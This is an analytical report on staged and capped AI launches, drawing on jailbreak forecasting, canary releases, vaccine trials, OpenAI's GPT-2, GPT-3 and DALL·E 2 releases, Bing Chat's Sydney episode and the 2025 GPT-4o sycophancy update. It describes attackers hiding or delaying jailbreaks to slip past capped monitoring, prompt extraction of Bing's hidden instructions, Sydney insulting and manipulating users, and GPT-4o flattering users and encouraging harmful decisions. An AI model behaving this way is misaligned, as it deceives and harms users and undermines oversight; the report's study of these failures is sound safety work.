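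A laboratory can learn more from a small sample if it measures near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful answer. Some prompts that the model usually refuses will work if someone sends them often enough. The researchers transformed each probability *r* into a score, −log(−log *r*), and plotted it against the logarithm of the share of prompts with a higher score. The points for the highest scores lay close to a straight line, so the researchers fitted a line to the top ten and extended it to estimate how dangerous the worst prompt would be in a much larger sample.

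Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on prompts that sought instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast how likely the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 was to obtain the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A laboratory could use the method on suspicious prompts from its launch window, and might learn that a jailbreak that had failed every time was close to working. But the simulated attackers did not learn from their failures. The forecasts also assume that later prompts resemble the early ones, and Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test cannot correct for changes over time.

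### Attackers who need time and attackers who wait

The rate of successful attacks is likely to change over time with real attackers. They have to get access, learn how the model responds and build tools, so the rate may start at zero and rise later. Suppose a new attack takes three weeks to develop. In the example, a 20% cap for five days and a 1% cap for 100 days both produce 100 million sessions, so they are equally informative under the formulas. But the five-day launch would end before the attack existed. A window therefore needs a minimum number of days as well as sessions.

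Some attackers will have a working jailbreak during the launch and decide not to use it. Every use risks exposing the method, so someone who wants to run a large fraud or sell the jailbreak to many customers gains more by waiting than someone who wants a single answer and has little reason to wait. In the example, the five days between detection and defence allow half an attack under a 1% cap and 50 at full use. Those who wait are probably planning to do the most, so a capped launch is likely to catch impatient people and miss some of the more dangerous attackers.

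Someone who holds back a jailbreak until the cap ends risks losing it, since somebody else may report it or the laboratory may block it by accident. That risk is small if the laboratory has announced that the cap will end in a few days, and larger if nobody outside knows when access will widen. The laboratory can also widen access in steps and keep the extra reviewers for a while after each one, when attacks that people have held back are most likely to appear.

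### Canary releases and the CrowdStrike update

Software engineers have long dealt with an easier version of this problem. In a canary release, they send a small part of live traffic to a new version and compare it with the old one before releasing it more widely. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's guidance on running reliable services, gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of requests. If engineers send it 5% of traffic, only 1% of all requests fail.

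Google assumes that detecting the fault and reverting to the old version take about as long with a canary as without one. This is reasonable for such a common fault, because 14 requests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The attack in the table needs 100 million sessions for the same chance. The canary therefore reduces harm both before and after detection, whereas capping usage reduces harm from a rare attack only after detection.

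Much of Google's advice still applies to AI launches. The more varied the requests, the more traffic engineers need for a representative sample. The first stage should be small and check for the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes, while later, larger stages can test subtler measures. For long jobs such as video encoding, a canary should last at least as long as one complete job. By the same reasoning, if a network intrusion takes three weeks, the launch window should be longer than that. Google also recommends running one canary at a time, so that engineers know which change caused a problem. If a laboratory replaces its classifier halfway through a launch, the clean sessions from before the change are weaker evidence about the new classifier.

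Google recommends basing the size and length of a canary on the typical failure rates of past canaries, not on hypothetical worst cases. This advice suits an AI laboratory less well than a company that releases software every day, because the laboratory has few comparable launches to learn from and may have capped the launch because of a hypothetical worst case.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released an update to its Falcon software without a canary, and the update crashed Windows computers around the world. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the update went out at 04:09 UTC and the company reversed it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Reversing the update did not repair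 computers that had already crashed, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to be back online.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. But this update was configuration data, which the company sends out quickly to help customers detect new threats and did not stage in the same way. If it had sent the update to 1% of those machines first, the crashes would probably have affected about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The company has since added staged releases for these updates, and it waits after each step to gather data.

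The fault had gone unnoticed through months of use. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one part of the software expected 21 inputs while another supplied only 20. The tests and the first four live updates, in March and April, accepted any value for the missing input, so the software never had to read it. One of the July updates required a specific value, and the computers crashed when the software tried to read it. More than four months without trouble had provided no evidence about this input because nothing had used it. Similarly, millions of clean sessions don't show whether a model's function is safe if nobody has tried to abuse it.

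The CrowdStrike update was also a defence, and AI laboratories take a similar risk when they rush out a new classifier. Testing the classifier on a small share of traffic first would lengthen the response lag. In the example, each extra day allows 10 successful attacks at full use but 0.1 under a 1% cap, so a cap also lets laboratories test a fix properly with much less harm from the delay.

The comparison with canaries fails when there is an adversary, because an attacker who knows that a launch is capped can postpone the attack, disguise it, or change it after the laboratory fixes the original weakness. A faulty update crashes computers whether or not engineers are running a canary, and the crash is easy to notice.

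### RotaShield and a harm too rare for the trials

Vaccine trials are a closer match for rare harms. RotaShield, which US regulators licensed on 31 August 1998, was a vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea in infants. After a dose, some infants developed intussusception, a dangerous condition in which one part of the bowel slides inside another. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a report from the US public health agency CDC, lists five cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 controls before licensing. The rates were about five and two per 10,000, but with so few cases the difference was not statistically significant.

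Researchers later put the extra risk at one in 5,000 to one in 11,000 vaccinated infants. At that rate, the vaccine would have caused only one or two extra cases in the trials, too few to distinguish from chance. The hint was still useful because it led regulators to have the condition listed on the package insert, an advisory committee to ask doctors to watch for it, and the CDC to begin checking reports early.

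By 7 July 1999, after about 1.5 million doses of the rotavirus vaccine, CDC had received 15 reports of intussusception. It expected 14 to 16 infants to develop the condition by chance within a week of a dose, so the total alone proved little. But CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* later estimated that about half of cases had gone unreported. The timing was also suspicious, because 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. On 16 July, ten and a half months after licensing, CDC recommended that doctors temporarily stop using the vaccine, and the manufacturer stopped distributing it at about the same time, according to CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*. Larger studies then confirmed the risk. In one of them, infants were 37 times more likely to develop the condition three to seven days after their first dose than infants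 who had not had the vaccine.

When Merck developed another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, it designed a trial around this one harm. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the rules the company set in advance. At least 60,000 infants had to complete the safety follow-up, half given the vaccine and half a placebo. An independent board could recommend stopping the trial if vaccine cases outnumbered placebo cases by too much. The trial would pass only if the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the vaccine's relative risk was ten or less. If the results were not clear enough, Merck would add infants in groups of 10,000, up to a maximum of 100,000.

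Merck's statisticians simulated the trial under these rules and found that a vaccine with no extra risk would pass 94% of the time, while one that multiplied the risk by six or more would almost certainly stop the trial early. With only about eight cases expected in total, even a limit of ten meant that the trial could pass only if no more than half of the cases were in the vaccine group.

RotaTeq passed a trial of about 70,000 infants but still carried some extra risk. *Childhood Intussusception* reports that studies after licensing found one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants in some countries, for both RotaTeq and a competing vaccine that had passed its own large trial. At that rate, the roughly 35,000 infants who received RotaTeq in the trial would have had less than one extra case among them. Countries kept using both vaccines because the trials had ruled out a risk as large as RotaShield's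 and rotavirus itself was a serious danger.

The risk after release is easier to estimate from a vaccine trial than from a capped launch. Infants react to a vaccine the same way during a trial as after it, so a larger trial gives a better estimate. Doctors and parents also want to report harm, whereas a successful attacker wants to hide it. A model's risk can rise sharply overnight if somebody publishes a method for misusing it, which does not happen with a vaccine.

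### Fixed dates and exit criteria

AI developers have often scheduled the stages of a release in advance. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes staged release as taking place over a predetermined time, but finds no standard length. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-2 in stages over nine months. Solaiman suggests that substantial research into a system's effects on society takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years. A staged release can also end sooner than planned. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and intended to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

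A fixed end date lets customers plan, lets outsiders check whether the laboratory kept to it, and stops a temporary restriction from continuing for commercial reasons. But the cap then ends on that date regardless of how much the laboratory has learned, and attackers can simply wait for it.

A laboratory can instead set exit criteria, conditions that it must meet before it widens access. Merck's trial is a good model because the company decided in advance how much evidence it needed, what would make it stop, and what it would do if the evidence was unclear. For an AI launch, the criteria would cover exposure, findings and fixes.

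Exposure means enough sessions and separate users, spread over a minimum number of days and over every function that the wider public will get. The criterion for findings might be that no serious attack pattern remains without a defence. On its own, this would reward a laboratory for poor monitoring, which finds fewer attacks. Merck avoided the problem by having staff contact families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, and they completed the follow-up for more than 99.9% of infants. A laboratory could require its monitoring to detect a minimum share of its testers' hidden attacks.

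Before counting a pattern as fixed, the laboratory should check that the defence stops reworded versions of the attack and does not block too much legitimate work. It can also measure its response lag through practice drills, which *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* suggests for responding to new risks. In the running example, if a fix takes 20 days in a drill instead of the planned five, the laboratory should expect 200 attacks during the response at full use, and may decide to keep the cap.

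Exit criteria don't have to slow a launch much. The 100 million clean sessions in the example would take 100 days at a constant 1% cap. A laboratory that ran at 1% for 10 days, 5% for six days and 20% for three days would reach the same number in 19 days, provided it found nothing that required a pause. Even at the 20% step, a newly detected attack would succeed only about 10 times while the laboratory responded, compared with 50 at full use. But 19 days is too short to catch an attack that takes three weeks to develop, so a laboratory worried about such attacks would have to stay longer at one of the steps.

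## OpenAI's early staged releases: GPT-2, the GPT-3 API and DALL·E 2

Between 2019 and 2022 OpenAI released three models in stages. It held back the larger versions of GPT-2, controlled who could build on GPT-3 and for what purpose, and admitted people to DALL·E 2 from a waiting list. The models are weak by the standards of 2026, and OpenAI worried more about fake news and spam than about network break-ins. But it published an account of each release, so outsiders can check what it found in the early stages.

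### GPT-2's four sizes

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continues whatever text it receives. It had trained four versions, ranging from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It published the smallest immediately and withheld the others because it feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the largest in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that OpenAI wanted to study each size before releasing the next, and to give the public time to get used to distrusting what it reads.

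GPT-2 never had a usage cap, because anyone could download the published versions and run them as often as they liked. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) uses "staged release" in this older sense, in which a developer releases a small model first and larger ones only if it observes no meaningful misuse. This method's weakness is that an absence of misuse with a small model may be poor evidence of how people would use a larger one. For example, if fake news only becomes convincing at 1.5 billion parameters, nobody will bother to produce it with a 124-million-parameter model.

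OpenAI therefore gave the withheld versions to four research partners. Cornell University studied whether people believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after someone had fine-tuned the model.

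The Cornell researchers picked the most readable of GPT-2's fake news stories and asked people to rate them. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two larger versions about 75% of the time, roughly the same as real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up study that did not hand-pick stories found a smaller gap between the two largest versions than between the 355-million version and the next one up. On this measure, the model OpenAI released in August was nearly as useful to a propagandist as the one it held back until November.

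At Middlebury, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing. The resulting models produced text consistent with each ideology, and an existing detector became much worse at recognising it as machine-written. The researchers found this realistic route to misuse through their own experiment, without waiting for an extremist to try it first.

OpenAI couldn't see what other people did with GPT-2, so it watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse and a few explicit plans, but no direct misuse and no sign of anyone sharing malicious code. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues blame press coverage of the launch for the discussion. If they are right, announcing that a model is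 too risky to release in full can attract people who want to misuse it.

The search would have missed criminal groups and governments with real expertise, which don't plan operations on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, but not what they had used them for. Its finding of "minimal evidence of misuse" is therefore fairly good evidence only about amateurs.

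### Weights on other people's computers

OpenAI could not reverse any stage of GPT-2's release. Users ran their copies on their own hardware, so no requests passed through OpenAI's servers, and deleting the original file would not have affected the copies. Users could also train a copy further, as the Middlebury researchers did, and pass on the result. Limiting downloads to approved people would have helped only a little because, as Solaiman points out, they can send the files to others.

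If OpenAI had discovered in June 2019 that spammers were using the 355-million-parameter version, it could have delayed the next larger version, but the spammers would have kept the model they had. Gipiškis and colleagues describe a safer order, where the developer offers the full model through an API before publishing the weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) recommends a similar trial period.

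### Whether the caution was warranted

The main argument for OpenAI's caution was that in February 2019 it did not know what people would do with convincing machine-written text, and a few months' delay would do little harm. The staging also gave researchers time to build detectors. OpenAI's first simple detector was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest version of GPT-2 but only 74% of the time on text from the largest, where guessing would score 50%. By November it had a detector that scored about 95% on the largest version. But the accuracy depended on how the user generated the text, and OpenAI acknowledged that publishing the detector could help people evade it.

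Critics could point to how easily other people rebuilt the model. A student at the Technical University of Munich replicated GPT-2 and, after talking to researchers, decided not to publish it. Two researchers at Brown University published a similar model in August 2019, partly to show that they could. OpenAI had tried to learn how far along such projects were but mostly failed, because researchers tend to keep results private until they publish.

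The developers of GROVER, a model that both writes and detects fake news, also objected. Their largest version recognised text from GROVER models with 92% accuracy, and they argued that releasing large text generators would help defenders. OpenAI agreed that release had benefits, but replied that it also enables misuse and that no detector is perfect.

Starting with the smallest version was sensible when the risks were unknown, but by August there was little reason to hold back the largest. A similar model was public, the Cornell results showed little difference between the two largest versions, and six months of monitoring had found no misuse. The last three months of delay probably protected few people. The staged release had more influence as a precedent. Solaiman and colleagues list several organisations that took a similarly cautious approach in 2019, including the software company Salesforce,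 which published a risk analysis alongside its own language model. Staged release was still controversial among researchers when Solaiman reviewed release methods in 2023.

### The GPT-3 API and the misuse OpenAI met

In June 2020 OpenAI launched an API for GPT-3, a much larger language model. It kept the weights on its own servers, so it could now see requests, limit them and cut customers off. OpenAI said in the launch announcement that it was starting with a private beta because it could not anticipate every consequence. It promised to end access for clearly harmful uses, such as harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

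Developers had to join a waiting list, and OpenAI vetted them by hand, according to ITPro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available*. OpenAI also reviewed what each application was for, and limited how much text a customer could process and how quickly they could send requests. These controls capped both the number of users and the usage per account. The review of applications also removed customers who admitted to a harmful purpose, so OpenAI then had to watch only those who had an acceptable purpose or claimed to have one.

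OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had concentrated on influence operations, in which people spread misleading political content. For Codex, a related model that writes computer code, it had worried about malware. It detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" who wanted GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, which had featured less prominently in its risk assessments.

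OpenAI had partly expected the spam, since its launch announcement named it. OpenAI says some of the misuse was new to it, while other kinds were familiar but more common than it had expected. A red team can list plausible harms without knowing which ones thousands of people will attempt. OpenAI learned this from real use and changed its detection and enforcement in response.

The beta also let OpenAI test its limit on the length of GPT-3's answers, which it had set because past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles by hand. It allowed a small number of customers longer answers and found that the limit had little effect on violations of its rules. It came to think that short posts might be the greater danger, because they can make misleading content look popular. A laboratory that had launched to everyone with the length limit in place might have credited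 the limit with preventing propaganda.

OpenAI found little evidence of influence operations, but that doesn't prove they were rare. A propagandist who asks for a few political posts a day may look like an ordinary copywriter, and is harder to spot than someone who advertises a fake cure thousands of times. OpenAI also admits that it responded slowly to some misuse because it had no clear policy, so part of the delay was spent deciding whether the behaviour was allowed.

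By March 2022 OpenAI had ended the waiting list, saying it was more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. The list had been in place for most of the period OpenAI was describing, so the company probably found most of this misuse while access was still limited. It did not publish the number of customers, the number of incidents of each kind or when it noticed them, although it hoped to share statistics later. According to a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), in November 2022 the company stopped requiring developers to register their applications and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead.

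### DALL·E 2's waiting list

DALL·E 2 generates images from written descriptions. Before its release, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to red-team it, and one of their main suggestions was to give it only to trusted users at first, according to a press report archived by the AI Incident Database. OpenAI did so in April 2022, starting with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, and then widened access in the steps below.

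| Date in 2022 | Who could get access | Use that OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| April | Trusted users | 200 people at first |
| 18 May | Up to 1,000 more people a week, from the waiting list | 3 million images so far |
| 20 July | 1 million people from the waiting list, over several weeks | Not given |
| 28 September | Anyone in a supported country who signed up | Over 1.5 million users, over 2 million images a day |
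| 3 November | Developers, through an API | Over 3 million users, over 4 million images a day |

The dates come from OpenAI's announcements at the time, except for the end of the waiting list, which comes from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022). The timeline at the end of OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) puts several of the early steps about a month earlier than those announcements do.

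Jang (2022) reports in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that, in the first few weeks, fewer than 0.05% of the images users downloaded or shared publicly were flagged as possible violations of OpenAI's content rules. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible. Confirmed violations therefore made up fewer than 15 in every 100,000 downloaded or shared images.

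The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant but who is responsible anyway* applied these percentages to all 3 million images and concluded that 450 had broken the rules. That is a misreading, because the published rates don't cover the many images that users will have made but neither downloaded nor shared. They also leave out violations that nobody flagged. The data came from hand-picked users, whom OpenAI had asked not to share realistic images of faces, so the rates were a poor basis for predicting how the public would behave.

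Review was much easier at this scale. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million images, there would have been fewer than 1,500 flags up to 18 May, which one person could have checked. At September's volume, the same rate would have produced up to 1,000 flags a day.

Before the July expansion, OpenAI improved its filters on written requests and adjusted its automated detection of violations. It also began to reject uploaded photographs that contained realistic faces, as well as attempts to depict celebrities and politicians. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says that early users' reports of biased images helped it design and test a fix. When someone asked for a "firefighter" without specifying race or gender, the system then produced a more varied set of people. In OpenAI's evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people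 of diverse backgrounds after the fix.

The treatment of faces in DALL·E 2 is the best example of staging in the three releases. OpenAI first asked a small group of testers not to share realistic faces, then built defences against deceptive images of real people. Once these defences could replace the restriction, it let testers share generated faces, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* reports. The number of users was still small at that point.

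OpenAI does not describe any attack in this period that its testers had failed to foresee. It had feared deceptive images of public figures from the start, and the preview helped it improve its defences against them. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the company also drew on its experience with DALL·E 2 when it compiled lists of blocked terms for DALL·E 3.

### Which release tested a usage cap

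Of the three releases, DALL·E 2 comes closest to a real test of a capped launch. OpenAI gave a small group the same kind of hosted access that the public would later get, measured violations, changed the safeguards and then admitted more people. The cap also limited use substantially. Before 18 May, users made roughly 60,000 to 170,000 images a day, or about 3% to 8% of the daily volume in September. The estimate is a range because it depends on which day in April the preview began.

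The limited release of DALL·E 2 was a better test of common violations than of rare attacks. At 1,000 people a week, OpenAI would have admitted only about 9,000 from the waiting list between 18 May and 20 July. If one user in 100,000 is able and willing to break the safeguards, as in the earlier illustration, there was less than a 10% chance that the 9,000 included such a person. OpenAI then invited a million people within weeks, and about ten such people would be expected in a group that size. There was no intermediate stage of 50,000 or 100,000 users in which the first of them might have appeared.

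The limits after July also look more commercial. OpenAI gave each user 50 free credits in the first month and 15 in each later month, and each request used one credit (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). Users could buy 115 more credits for $15. This still capped free use per account, but a spammer could pay to exceed the cap.

The GPT-3 beta also capped usage, and it produced the more surprising findings. But OpenAI selected customers by purpose and published no measure of how much they used the model, so outsiders cannot tell how small the limited stage was or how quickly it revealed the medical spam. GPT-2's staged release limited how capable the public model was, and OpenAI had no way of observing its use, so it was not a test of capped usage.

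The few numbers OpenAI published about DALL·E 2 are more than outsiders usually get. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which compares how much AI developers disclose, found that seven companies described the stages of a model's release, but none gave detailed usage statistics for its main model.

### A board to review early access

In all three releases OpenAI decided who got early access. That control lets a developer favour friendly researchers or avoid people who might embarrass it. Auditors may also soften their criticism if they depend on the developer for access to its next model.

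OpenAI's agreements with its GPT-2 partners show how that dependence can arise. Partners had to send OpenAI a manuscript 30 days before submitting it for publication and could not publish without OpenAI's written approval. The agreements limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's. However, OpenAI could refuse approval only on safety grounds, and it published Middlebury's unflattering results. A partner that hoped to study the next model still had a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

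Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, proposed a review board to advise on which outside researchers get access to a model. They objected to each developer setting its release policy alone, because a single unsafe release could cause significant harm and because developers could learn from one another. A developer would announce which models were available, and researchers would submit short proposals explaining what access they needed and how they would manage the risks. At least three board members, one of them from the developer, would assess each proposal, and the board would recommend approval, rejection or deferral. The board would include people from universities, industry and civil society, because the public would not trust one that developers dominated.

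The developer would still make the final decision. Liang and colleagues expected publicity to discourage it from ignoring the board, since outsiders would see when it did. That might work for an ordinary disagreement about a research project, but it is a weaker check on a company that wants to keep a critic away from an important launch, because the company can call the critic a security risk and keep the details confidential. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* instead suggests that governments consider mandatory audits, so that developers can't grant access only to "favored auditors".

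Liang and colleagues also limited their board to research access, excluding releases to users for testing or in finished products. The board could have chosen GPT-2's partners, but not GPT-3's customers or the people on DALL·E 2's waiting list. Reviewing individual proposals would hardly have worked for those groups anyway, since admitting 1,000 people a week with three reviewers each would require 3,000 reviews a week. For a capped launch, a board could more realistically set the admission rules, reserve some places for independent testers and fill the rest by lottery.

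## Faults that small tests missed: Bing Chat in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2025

Microsoft tested its Bing chatbot on users in India months before launching it in February 2023. In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on a small number of users before giving it to everyone. Both companies then released a product with a fault that users noticed within days. The faults came mainly from the models' own behaviour, not from attackers, so nobody was trying to hide them from the testers.

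### Bing Chat's limited preview

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened the new Bing as a limited preview on desktop computers. Anyone could try a few sample queries, but full access required joining a waiting list, from which the company planned to admit millions within weeks. According to GeekWire, Microsoft confirmed five weeks later that the preview had been running an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released under that name.

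Users soon began posting strange exchanges. The Jakarta Post (2023) described posts in which the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022 and scolded a user for disputing its accuracy. Other users reported getting a racist joke and advice on hacking a Facebook account. The best-known exchange was a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) recounts that the chatbot called itself Sydney, declared its love for Roose and claimed that he was not happily married.

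Sydney was Microsoft's internal codename for the chatbot, which was never supposed to reveal it, as O'Reilly's *Sydney and the Bard* points out. Users also got the chatbot to disclose the hidden instructions its operator had given it, which is called prompt extraction. The software developer Simon Willison suspected that a leaked set of these instructions controlled much of Bing's behaviour. The extraction was a mild attack, and the preview exposed it while access was still limited.

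### Microsoft's explanation and the turn limits

Microsoft reported on the first week in a post in its blog series *The new Bing & Edge*. It had given access to people in more than 169 countries, and 71% of their ratings of the AI's answers were positive. But in conversations of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone that Microsoft had not intended. The company thought that very long conversations confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes imitated the user's tone. It expected most users never to see the unintended tone, which took a lot of prompting to produce. It also admitted that it had not fully envisioned people chatting with a search engine for entertainment, which is presumably how many of the long conversations began.

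On 17 February Microsoft limited each user to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its reply. After five turns the user had to clear the conversation and start again. Microsoft justified the limits in another post in its *The new Bing & Edge* series, saying that the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages.

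One per cent is a small share of customers to inconvenience, but it is common enough to find in testing. If 1% of chats are that long, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Anyone who read a few hundred complete conversations from the preview would probably have seen how people behaved in long ones.

Microsoft began easing the limits within four days, as the table shows.

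| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 |

Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reported the first increase, and Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) reported the rise to eight turns. Digital Trends (2023) covered the changes of 24 February and 8 March, and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023) covered the last change.

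These limits capped usage per account, but they also capped the length of a conversation, which is closer to switching off a function. They protected users immediately but stopped Microsoft from observing the kind of conversation that had caused the trouble. Microsoft had found the problem in conversations of 15 or more questions, so good behaviour at six, eight or ten turns was weak evidence that longer conversations were safe. Only the last increase in the table, about six weeks after the first limit, raised the cap past 15.

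Besides setting limits, Microsoft began testing an option that let users choose the tone of the chat, and Bing started to decline questions about its feelings or about Sydney. When a Microsoft vice-president announced the move to ten turns, he credited steady engineering progress but gave no figures. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the company had measured an improvement in long conversations or was responding to users' requests for longer ones, which it had acknowledged when it first raised the limits.

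### The complaints from India

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but Microsoft had already tested outside the lab. On 23 November 2022 a user in India complained on the company's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude after the user compared it to another robot. According to the complaint, when the user threatened to report it, Sydney replied that nobody would listen and that the user was "irrelevant and doomed".

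Mollman could not independently confirm that these replies were genuine, but they closely resemble the ones that became famous in February. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, notes that the user posted them a week before ChatGPT came out. A hoaxer would have had to invent Sydney's manner months before most people had heard of it. Marcus (2023), in *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, reproduces another forum post, from 5 December, about similar behaviour.

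Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote in February 2023 that the chatbot Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that Parakhin later acknowledged his team had missed some cases.

One reason is that the complaints probably didn't reach the chatbot's engineers. The support agent who answered on the forum didn't seem to know that the chatbot existed, and asked whether the post was about Bing. The team was also looking for other problems. In a longer version of Parakhin's message, which a reader copied into the comments on Marcus's newsletter, he said his team had been "focusing on accuracy, RAI issues, security" (RAI means responsible AI). Insults from a chatbot could easily have counted as a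 responsible AI issue, but only if someone had thought to look for them.

Matsakis thinks executives can be forgiven for missing a few forum posts, but not for being surprised. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew another chatbot, Tay, in less than a day, after users provoked it into writing racist and sexist messages. Matsakis's criticism is fair, because Tay should have been reason enough to have testers try to provoke Sydney and to read what happened when users in India did so.

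A later report suggests that some people did notice. Roose (2024) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, who said that Microsoft had tested an early GPT-4 in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first denied using any OpenAI model there, but after the article appeared it confirmed that Bing had run "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later.

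Kokotajlo also said that the board learned of the test through reports of Bing acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop the wider release. Microsoft confirmed that it had tested an early model without the review, but the claim about strange behaviour rests on what Kokotajlo heard. If he is right, the reports reached people whose job was to act on them, and better monitoring would not have helped. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a *New Yorker* investigation which reported that OpenAI had advised against the Indian test. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* describes a similar warning in early 2023 against integrating the model without more training.

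It is still unclear which model the user was using in November. Microsoft said that Sydney's tests in India began in late 2020 and used earlier models, and the early GPT-4 produced only some of the results in its test. If an older model wrote the insults, Microsoft had some reason to hope that the new one would behave better. If the early GPT-4 wrote them, the test had found the same fault that newspapers later reported on their front pages. Either way, a single transcript would have given Microsoft's testers something specific to try on the new model before February.

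### The update that made GPT-4o flatter people

OpenAI regularly changes the model behind ChatGPT without giving it a new name. One of its methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data.

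Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Users often like agreement, so rewarding the model for thumbs-up ratings probably made it more sycophantic.

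Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations and received lines that celebrated hunger.

Before OpenAI released the update, its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, who played no part in this fault. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its deployment tests tracked it.

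OpenAI's experts also talked to the model. Some worried about the change in its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy specifically. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users while others kept the old one. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI weighed a few testers' impressions against the positive evaluations and A/B test results, and decided to launch.

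The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. This change reduced much of the harm. On Monday OpenAI began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

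OpenAI reacted quickly once it recognised the fault, but it had finished the rollout about a day after starting it, so everyone already had the new version by then. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

### Why the live comparison passed

The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers people preferred side by side, and how much they used the model. These are reasonable ways to find out whether users like a model, but not whether they like its answers because they are good or because they are flattering. A sycophantic model may do better on all three measures than an honest one.

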